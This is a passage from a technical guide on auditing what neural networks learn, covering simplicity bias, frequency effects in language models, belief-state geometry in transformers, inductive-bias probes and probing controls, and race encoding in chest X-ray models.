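More data may not always be enough. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had such an extreme simplicity bias that they failed to learn some noisy data sets researchers had constructed.

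### Equally well learned variables can differ inside the network

In the examples so far, the network could use different variables to predict the same label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) instead gave each variable its own output in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to output an easy variable, the value of one input bit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The trained networks output both with perfect accuracy on new examples.

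The researchers measured how much of the variation in the hidden activations each variable explained. The easy variable explained far more than the hard one, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy variable, and almost no separation by the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two directions, the network still computed the easy variable perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was no better than chance.

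Training on the hard variable first narrowed this gap but did not close it, so the order of learning accounted for part of it. Networks with nearly the same behaviour on training and test data therefore had different representations, depending on which variable they had learned first. Variables present in 10% of the examples also explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%, though the networks output both with perfect accuracy.

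An audit therefore needs separate predictions of whether the network encodes a variable and how prominent that variable is. A rare, complex variable may take up little of the representation and still determine an output. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by shifting activations along each variable's direction. They could flip the network's answer for either the easy or the hard variable without changing its answer for the other, and the hard variable needed a smaller shift. A related paper, *Representation biases* (2025), adds that the prominent easy variables do affect behaviour, so finding them is useful, but an analysis that finds only those can miss others that matter.

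Whether a network favours easy variables depends on its architecture and task. When Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report colour, shape and texture, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, represented shape most strongly, even though they too learned colour first. With three objects in each image and only two possible answers per question, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. Predictions should therefore be based on results from the same architecture and a similar task where possible.

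### Frequency in language models

Language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, with millions of facts that differ enormously in how often they occur. Research on simpler word-embedding models, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, has found that they learn the strongest modes of a table of how often words occur together. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on this finding.

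Merullo and colleagues looked for a similar link in full language models, using 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it takes many nonlinear steps to get from its middle-layer representation of Miles Davis, s, to the final representation that produces "trumpet", o. A *linear relational embedding* approximates these steps with one formula, o ≈ Ws + b.

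The researchers find W by measuring how small changes in s alter o for eight examples and averaging the results. The same W and b then have to work for every musician. To test the formula, the researchers use it to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead. The *causality score* is the proportion of such edits that succeed.

Relations whose subjects and objects occurred together more often in the training text tended to have higher causality scores, with a correlation of 0.82. The average score for a relation exceeded 0.9 once its subject-object pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held regardless of how far training had progressed when the relation reached the threshold.

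A model may still answer correctly when the count is below the threshold. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars when its prompt included five examples, although stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was 44%. A low count is therefore a reason to expect a less linear representation, which a probe that tests only for linear directions may miss.

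Three models are too few to show that larger models need fewer examples, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. OLMo-1B has about a billion weights and the other two have six or seven billion, but GPT-J also had different training text, and its counts came from whole documents instead of training sequences. The correlation of 0.82 also doesn't show that frequency causes the linear form. Relations with high counts may also have clearer names or fewer possible answers, and Merullo and colleagues did not vary the counts to test this.

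A follow-up, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution. It tested 28 relations in the newer OLMo-3-7B. The quality of the linear formula had a correlation of only 0.46 with how often subject and object occurred together, and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. How strongly the model already associated the subject with the answer after the neutral prompt "is known for" was a better predictor than either, at 0.74, even though this measure used no information about the relation.

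The two studies are not directly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues used rank correlations and whole-document counts, and measured how often the formula gave the same answer as the model, which is an easier test than editing. Their results also give some support to frequency. Among countries whose capital is not their largest city, the formula named the capital for 7 of the 9 in the standard benchmark, but for only 5 of 13 others that appear less often in text. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) presents Merullo and colleagues' finding as a step towards the conditions that determine when linear representations arise, but on the newer evidence, frequency looks more like one useful predictor among several.

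The method mentioned earlier for estimating word counts in undisclosed training text infers frequency from linear form. Merullo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to OLMo-7B, where they knew the counts, and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of the objects, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they fitted it to GPT-J and applied it to OLMo-7B, the figures were 49% and 41%. For pairs of terms, it was barely better than guessing the average.

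Individual estimates can be badly wrong. The method put the count for "Boötes", a constellation, at 974,550 when the true count was 2,817. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the method gave 5,826 when the researchers tested the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 when they tested the fact that she was Prince Harry's. Such estimates might show whether a whole subject area was common in the training data, but an auditor shouldn't rely on them for a single name.

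### Changing the training data

Researchers have to change frequency to learn whether it has an effect. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models of 163 million weights in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. The models had to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training text, so a model that picks the more frequent name gets this question wrong.

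At each stage of training, the researchers tested which simple rule best predicted the model's answers. With a suitable mix of ordinary text and practice questions, the models first chose the more frequent country, then whichever came first or last in the question, and finally used the countries' areas. When practice questions made up 0.01% of the training data or less, the models never learned to use the areas. At 1%, they skipped the rule based on position in the question.

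Chan and colleagues then selected text in which every country appeared about equally often. The frequency stage became much weaker, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This experiment provides causal evidence, which Merullo and colleagues did not have. However, selecting different text also changes the topics it covers, and Chan and colleagues could not fully control for this.

The larger OLMo-2 models, which were trained on natural text, went through the stages in the same order. The versions with 1 and 7 billion weights never learned to compare areas, while those with 13 and 32 billion did. The researchers did not change these models' training data, so the causal evidence is limited to the small models. The study also examined the models' answers instead of their hidden representations. It helps predict what a model will use at a given stage, but does not establish whether any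 learned feature tracks how familiar a name is.

Frequency also matters when developers continue training an existing model. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that how often a name occurred was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned new facts about it. The models learned facts about common names but later partly forgot them, and they never learned some facts about rare names.

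### Writing down the predictions

For each variable in the inventory, an auditor can record four things before probing the trained network:

1. **Ease.** Train a probe on an untrained copy of the network and note its score and the chance level. If the developers started from a pretrained model, use that model instead. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a language model learned codes for medical terms faster, and in the end more accurately (100% against 60%), when it had already partly known them.
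2. **Predictivity.** Calculate how often the variable alone would give the right label, and note any easier variable that does as well.
3. **Frequency.** Count how often each value occurs. For facts in text, count how often the two terms occur in the same training sequence.
4. **Order.** Use the first three to rank the variables by when the network should learn them. If the developers saved copies of the network during training, the auditor can check this ranking directly.

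The table shows how this might look for the 1,000 training caps, with invented probe scores and two extra variables. Lamp glare appears on 300 of the red caps. Cracked rims are rare and occur equally often in both classes.

| Variable | Ease (chance 50%) | Predictivity | Frequency | Order | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99% | 100% | 500 of each colour | First | Easy to read and prominent |
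| Shape | 70% | 100% | 500 of each shape | Later, if at all | Harder to read than colour, perhaps below 70% |
| Lamp glare | 90% | 80% | 300 images | No separate stage | At or below 90% |
| Cracked rim | 52% | 50% | 10 images | Never | No better than the untrained network |

No formula combines the four entries, so the last column is a judgement. Predicting an order or a direction is safer than predicting an exact score. The auditor should also decide in advance what would count as a failed prediction, and test several networks trained from different random starting weights, because results from one network are a poor predictor of results from another when the variable is hard. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to recognise texture, the hardest of their three variables, resembled one another less than networks trained to recognise shape (an average similarity of 0.41 against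 0.62).

If shape is easier to read than colour, the auditor should first check the architecture, since ResNets sometimes favour shape. The auditor should then check the inventory, which may have missed red squares in the training set.

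## Check whether the network has recovered the process behind the data

The predictions so far concern which variables a network will learn first and which will be easiest to read. Researchers can predict much more when they know the process that generated the data or can describe its statistics with a formula. They can then derive the exact shape that the hidden representations should form and measure how closely a network matches it.

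### Beliefs about a hidden state

A *hidden Markov process* produces a sequence of symbols while moving between states that an observer can't see. The next state depends only on the current one. One such process, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, it has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits a letter based on the resulting state. State 1 emits A 85% of the time, and B and C 7.5% of the time each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

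An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can keep a *belief*, a probability for each state, and update it with Bayes' rule. For each new letter, the observer first adjusts the probabilities for a possible move between states, then multiplies each state's probability by how often that state emits the letter, and finally rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Before the first letter, each state has a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the belief becomes 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Allowing for a move then changes the probabilities to 0.7725, 0.1138 and 0.1138. If the next letter is B, multiplying them by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.1632, gives the new belief in the table.

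| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, then A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, then B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |
| B, then A | 59.3% | 35.5% | 5.2% |

After the letter x, the updated belief is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each current state and next state, the probability of making that move and emitting x. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator.

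The three probabilities add up to 1, so two coordinates are enough to plot each belief as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter maps all the possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy of the figure near one corner. Repeating this for three letters produces copies within copies, so the set of possible beliefs is a fractal.

### Finding the fractal in a transformer

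In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next letter in Mess3 sequences. (The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer adds to and passes on, here 64 numbers for each letter.) The network saw only the letters, not the states. The researchers computed the correct belief *b* for every possible input, recorded the network's final activation vector *a*, and fitted a linear map, *b* ≈ W*a* + c. This map is a probe that reads a whole belief instead of a single label. The mapped activations formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle.

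The researchers checked whether a map from 64 numbers to three was flexible enough to produce the fractal from almost any activations. They shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but paired each activation with the wrong point. The fitted map then put every input near the centre of the triangle. With the correct pairing, a map fitted to 20% of the inputs placed the other 80% about as accurately as a map fitted to all of them. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it.

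In Mess3, beliefs that are far apart also give very different forecasts of the next letter, so the network might represent only the forecast, which it has to compute anyway. The researchers therefore tested a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts can have 36 different beliefs, and many of them give the same forecast for the next bit.

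The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations fitted the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between forecasts. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains, and 1 is perfect.) The distinctions are useful because beliefs that give the same forecast for the next bit can give different forecasts for later bits. The whole figure appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers, so an auditor who checked only the last layer would have missed it.

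As with any probe, the match does not show that the network uses the beliefs or applies Bayes' rule internally. A mismatch would not be conclusive either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Later work on belief states

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a one-layer transformer computes the beliefs. Bayesian updating processes the letters one at a time, but *attention*, the operation that brings in information from earlier positions, handles them all in parallel. The researchers predicted that attention would start from the long-run average belief and add a separate correction for each letter, with less weight for letters further back. For a version of Mess3 that moves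 to each of the other two states with probability 15%, the weight should be multiplied by 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 for each step back.

The trained network's weights closely followed this rule. Its activations after attention formed a different fractal, which the theory also predicted, and the rest of the layer turned that fractal into the belief fractal. A mismatch in the middle of a network can therefore be a normal part of the computation.

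The final match between the recovered and exact beliefs is only approximate. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had, and the error in the recovered beliefs kept falling. In a single run ten times longer than those, the error eventually rose and began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't express the exact beliefs, so it may settle on a nearby approximation. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how much error to accept.

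Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes at once and merged their outputs into a single stream of 432 symbols. Nothing in the symbols indicated that there were five processes. A joint representation of all possible combinations would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately needs two per process, or ten in total. In the trained network, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variation, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135.

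The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which made the best beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. The networks still learned to represent the processes separately first, even though this loses information, and used more dimensions only later in training. If developers stop training early, a network may therefore treat related variables as independent.

The experiments above all used artificial symbols. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead hid a process in ordinary-looking prose. The process had eight states in a ring and could move only to a neighbouring state. Its state determined which of eight unrelated directions, taken from a sparse autoencoder, Jerpelea pushed an existing language model's activations along as it wrote the text. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone.

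A linear map recovered the ideal beliefs about the hidden state with an R² of 0.49. A control network scored 0.41 on the same text, even though its training text came from a process that jumped between the eight states at random. Most of the 0.49 therefore came from identifying the states, which is possible without learning that they form a ring.

The arrangement of the states was better evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and looked for a circle. Just after a switch, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone could create a circle. Jerpelea therefore used only the text before each document's first switch. The true order of the states fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, while in the control networks it ranked near the middle. The circle explained 38% of the variation among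 the eight averages, so it was only part of the arrangement.

### Why months form a circle

Jerpelea built the ring into the text, but some rings occur naturally in language. Language models represent the months of the year roughly as a circle, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives this shape from word counts.

The derivation starts from the co-occurrence table mentioned earlier. Word-embedding models learn the strongest modes of this table. Each score in the table measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. For two months, the score depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February score about the same as July and August, and December is as close to January as to November. This property is called *translation symmetry* because moving both months forward by the same amount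 leaves the score unchanged.

Number the months from 0 to 11, and let c(d) be the score for months d apart. Now take a wave with k cycles per year, whose value at month m is cos(2πkm/12). Multiplying the table by this wave gives

Σ c(d) cos(2πk(m + d)/12) = λₖ cos(2πkm/12), where λₖ = Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/12)

Both sums run over all 12 values of d. The sine terms cancel because the score is the same forwards and backwards in time. The table returns the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is one of the table's modes and λₖ is its strength. The matching sine wave has the same strength. These waves are called Fourier modes.

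Suppose the score is 6 for a month with itself and falls by 1 for each month of separation, reaching 0 for months half a year apart. Apart from the constant mode, which shifts all the months together, the strongest waves for these invented scores have one cycle per year and a strength of 14.9. The next strongest have three cycles and a strength of 2. The two main coordinates of month m are then proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which place the months at evenly spaced points on a circle. Faster waves add smaller variations in other dimensions.

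The researchers found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden layers of large language models. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, which the researchers also found. The proofs cover only word-embedding models, whereas language models can also adjust to context. For example, "May" is a verb as well as a month, and when a prompt made the meaning clear, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer.

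If the circle came only from passages that mention two months, removing those passages should destroy it. The researchers tested this by deleting every month-with-month score from a table of 25,000 words from the English Wikipedia. Word vectors built from the remaining scores still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (The researchers left May out when they plotted it.)

The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not. The time of year acts as a hidden variable that affects much of the vocabulary, and deleting 144 scores out of 625 million hardly changes its effect. An auditor who counted only how often two months occur together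 would have wrongly predicted that the circle would disappear.

### Good predictions of orbits without Newton's laws

In each of these cases, researchers looked for a predicted shape in a network's activations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts its data well also relies on the process behind the data when it learns a new task.

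They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they will move. These quantities are the system's *state*.

The researchers developed the *inductive-bias probe* to test whether the network had adopted this state. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. To apply the probe, the researchers train copies of the network on small new tasks and examine how the copies generalise, whereas the probes described earlier read activations.

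The method is easiest to follow in one of the paper's simpler examples, an agent that moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network (continue its training) on 100 sequences of moves with these labels.
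3. Repeat this with new random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
4. Compare the copies' answers on other sequences.

If the network treats position as the state, any given copy should give the same answer for sequences that end in the same place, and often give different answers for sequences that end in different places. The researchers score these two properties separately, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same answer would score perfectly on the first.

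The transformer always predicted a legal next move on the line, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. In the board game Othello, it scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer that learned the same small tasks from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had not helped. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves, which is enough to choose a legal move but not to work out who has more pieces.

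For the planets, the researchers replaced the random labels with numbers calculated from the Newtonian state, and compared the network with a simple model that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with similar states. The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values, but its predictions were poor.

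Finally, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in many solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and in several the force did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the model that received the true state. The details of the formulas mean little, because a formula search can turn noisy predictions into strange equations, but the force predictions were poor regardless of the search. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both move noticeably, did not solve the problem.

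### A reply: Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear map from the network's symbols to true positions had an R² of only 0.86, and this imprecision makes it hard to calculate the distances on which gravity depends.

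Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own errors. They also varied how many past positions it could see. For short time steps, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that receives only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. One that receives a hundred can fit an ellipse to the path and extend it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained the orbits.

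| Positions visible | Fit to forces (R²) | Fit to ellipse parameters (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's description because it has learned Kepler's. The network that saw more positions made better long-range predictions. An R² of 0.9 can be weak evidence, since each network in the table reached about that level on the description it represented less well.

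But the reply does not overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues simulated simpler orbits, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength, and used linear maps to read the forces from their networks' activations. They did not fine-tune the networks on new tasks, so it is unknown whether the network with the accurate forces would pass the inductive-bias probe.

### Why the results differ

The difference is partly due to what each training task requires. A network needs the equivalent of the full belief to predict Mess3 as well as possible, but it can predict an orbit by extending an ellipse, without calculating any forces. Before testing, a validation team can look for such substitutes by asking what else would predict the training data equally well.

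This doesn't fully explain Othello, because two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different moves later, just as two beliefs about the XOR process can give the same prediction now but different predictions later. Shai and colleagues also used a different method from Vafa and colleagues. They read beliefs from a frozen network, while Vafa and colleagues retrained the network and examined its answers. Other researchers have used probes to read the board from Othello networks, so a network may encode the board without relying on it when it learns a new task. Nobody gave the Mess3 network new tasks in the experiments described here, and it might have failed them too.

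Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in systems that control simulated devices, such as a cart balancing a pole. A component of each system predicts how the system's hidden representation will change after each action. The researchers compared these predictions with the representations the system computed from what actually happened. Some systems that worked from camera images earned high rewards even though their predictions were poor after a few steps.

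In one system, the researchers removed the parts trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the predictions alone. Performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks when the system worked from images. The removed parts had been compensating for poor predictions, so the problem could not be detected from the reward.

All of these tests need a correct answer to compare with the network. The researchers had the transition probabilities for Mess3, a simulator for the orbits and the cart, and word counts and a symmetry they could check for the months. Nobody can write down the process that generates chest X-rays. Shai and colleagues note that even when a process is known, exact beliefs become impossible to compute if it is large enough. The inductive-bias probe has a similar limit because, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to specify the state to test for.

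An auditor can still plant a known process in real data, as Jerpelea did, or test the network on a part of the data that has simple statistics, such as dates. A network that passes has recovered that part, but it may have learned a shortcut elsewhere in the data.

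## Test whether a variable can be read from the hidden layers

Many variables in the inventory already have labels, such as a patient's age or a scanner's maker, even when nobody knows the process behind the data. These labels are enough to train a probe, a model that predicts a variable from the network's frozen activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls the basic idea simple but reviews several limitations, and much of the work in probing goes into ruling out other explanations for a high score.

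### How to train a probe

For a yes/no variable, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the activation vector, w is the direction the probe reads, b shifts the result up or down, and p is the probability that the variable is present. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

(average of −log of the probability given to the correct answer) + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in its training examples. This penalty is called regularisation, and λ sets its strength.

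The two-pixel layer described earlier returned (0.6, 0.3) when the first pixel was brighter and (0, 0.3) when the pixels were swapped. A probe with w = (5, 0) and b = −1.5 gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 that the first pixel is brighter, so it classifies both inputs correctly. For a variable with several values, the probe computes one weighted sum per value and converts the sums to probabilities. For a number such as age, the weighted sum is the prediction.

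The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose several layers, because readability changes with depth. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) reports how well linear probes read age from three models of retinal photographs. From a third of the way through each model to its end, R² rose from 0.16 to 0.18 in one and fell from 0.14 to 0.07 in another. In the third it fell from 0.14 to −0.22, which is worse than always guessing the average age.
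2. Freeze the network and record its activations for every example, so that only the probe learns.
3. Choose examples in which the variable does not always occur with another one. On the original plastic caps, a "shape" probe could score 100% by reading colour. It needs some red squares and blue rounds, even if the network never saw any.
4. Split the examples by independent unit, such as the patient or the document. If scans of one patient are in both the training and test parts, the probe can recognise the patient instead of reading the variable. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) therefore keeps all of a patient's images in one part.
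5. Fit the probe on the training part, choose λ on a validation part, and report the score on the test part.
6. Repeat with other random seeds and splits.

When two layers have similar probe scores, the random seed can change which layer scores higher. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, an early language model. With one seed, the first layer scored 97.48% and the second 97.31%. With another, the scores were 97.38% and 97.48%.

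The network's own training data also matter for the split, because a probe's score on images the network has already seen may not hold for new patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that the images used to train one X-ray model, RAD-DINO, included 114,625 of the study's 125,992 test X-rays.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

If a linear probe can read a variable, the next layer can read it in one step, because it also starts by computing weighted sums. A nonlinear probe is a small network with one or two hidden layers. It can find information stored in a more complicated form, but it may also do the computation that researchers want to attribute to the network being tested.

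*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains that in the extreme case, where a representation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, just as it could from the raw input. Barez and colleagues note that when only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the network may store the variable in a nonlinear form, or the probe may be computing it from something else. They recommend using the simplest probe that works.

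A linear probe can also fail because of how the variable is labelled. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the game Othello. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were right only about 75% of the time in every layer. Changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised accuracy to 90.8% in the first layer and 99.5% in the last.

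*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones. To recover the colour, a probe must combine ownership with whether the move is odd or even, which is an XOR problem that no weighted sum can solve. The network had encoded the board linearly, but by ownership rather than by colour, which the researchers had tried first.

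### Controls for a high score

Each control rules out a different explanation for a probe's success.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | The classes are unequal |
| Train a probe on the input alone | The variable is easy to read without the network |
| Probe an untrained network | The information survives random processing |
| Probe a network trained on unrelated data | General-purpose features are enough |
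| Train the probe on random labels | The probe has memorised the answers |
| Measure description length | The probe needs great flexibility or a lot of data |

Guessing that every Othello square is empty is right 52.95% of the time, according to *Emergent World Representations* (2022), so the 75% accuracy for black and white is less impressive than it looks. One remedy is to use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. With two classes, always guessing the same class then scores 50%.

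The 75% looks even weaker against an input-only baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained probes on a record of where each player had placed discs, ignoring any later changes of colour. Adding the network's activations did not improve accuracy for black and white (−0.001), but it raised accuracy for "mine" and "theirs" by 0.18. Only the result for "mine" and "theirs" shows that the network had kept track of the colour changes.

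In text, an input-only baseline can use short strings of characters, as in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026). For chest X-rays, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a study that identified patients' race from counts of grey levels alone.

An untrained network can also be a strong baseline, as it was for the toy images described earlier. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained version. Judging by accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost no information about parts of speech to that layer.

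### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" as a preposition. These labels have no grammatical pattern, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

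| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, generally did not.

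Selectivity was also higher for the second layer of the trained ELMo network (31.4) than for the untrained version (20.6), although their accuracies were almost equal. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

But a high score on random labels can come from the representation rather than the probe. If word identity is easy to read from the activations, the representation helps the probe predict random labels too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the representation is no help with random labels. In that paper, a probe that other tests had rated the most selective scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective.

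The random labels should depend on whatever property the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns them to positions in a chain of reasoning, because position alone partly predicted the real label. For X-rays, they could depend on the scanner model. Assigning random labels to individual patients would be useless, because no patient appears in both the training and test parts.

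### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine that two people have the same activations but only one of them, the sender, knows the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels in full, and both people train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then make the next block cheaper to send, because a label to which it gives probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. They retrain the probe after each block. The total cost is

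L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The first block has t₁ labels, each with K possible values. The sum covers the labels yᵢ in all later blocks and uses, for each block, the probe trained on the blocks before it.

The labels take fewer bits to encode when the variable is easier for the probe to find. Suppose there are 100 yes/no labels, and the first 10 take 10 bits. If the probe then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 for each of the next 10 labels and 0.95 for each of the last 80, those two groups take 3.2 and 5.9 bits, for a total of 19.1. If the probe learns more slowly and gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 instead, the total is 61.2 bits.

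On the layer of ELMo that represents each word without its context, a flexible probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), so ranking by accuracy gave the wrong order. Description length gave the right order, since the code for the real labels was shorter (173,000 bits) than the code for the random ones (302,000 bits). Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of the ten probe settings, while description length was right in all ten.

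The method also showed the effect of training more clearly than accuracy did. In another experiment, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% when random weights replaced the trained ones above the word layer, but the code was 53% longer for the random weights.

### Reading race from chest X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. The researchers could also read race from a network trained to detect disease, and concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) uses the same data to examine whether being able to read race from a network supports that conclusion.

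The scans came from two data sets, CheXpert (127,118 scans of 42,884 patients) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 scans of 43,209 patients). In CheXpert, 78% of the scans were of White patients, 15% of Asian patients and 7% of Black patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the shares were 77%, 4% and 19%. No patient appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

The researchers trained a network to detect 14 conditions, froze it up to its last hidden layer of 1,024 numbers, and replaced the output layer with a linear probe, a new layer that predicted race. They repeated the test with a network trained to detect disease using only White patients, a network trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, and a network with random weights. The table gives the AUROC on CheXpert for distinguishing each group from the other two.

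| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

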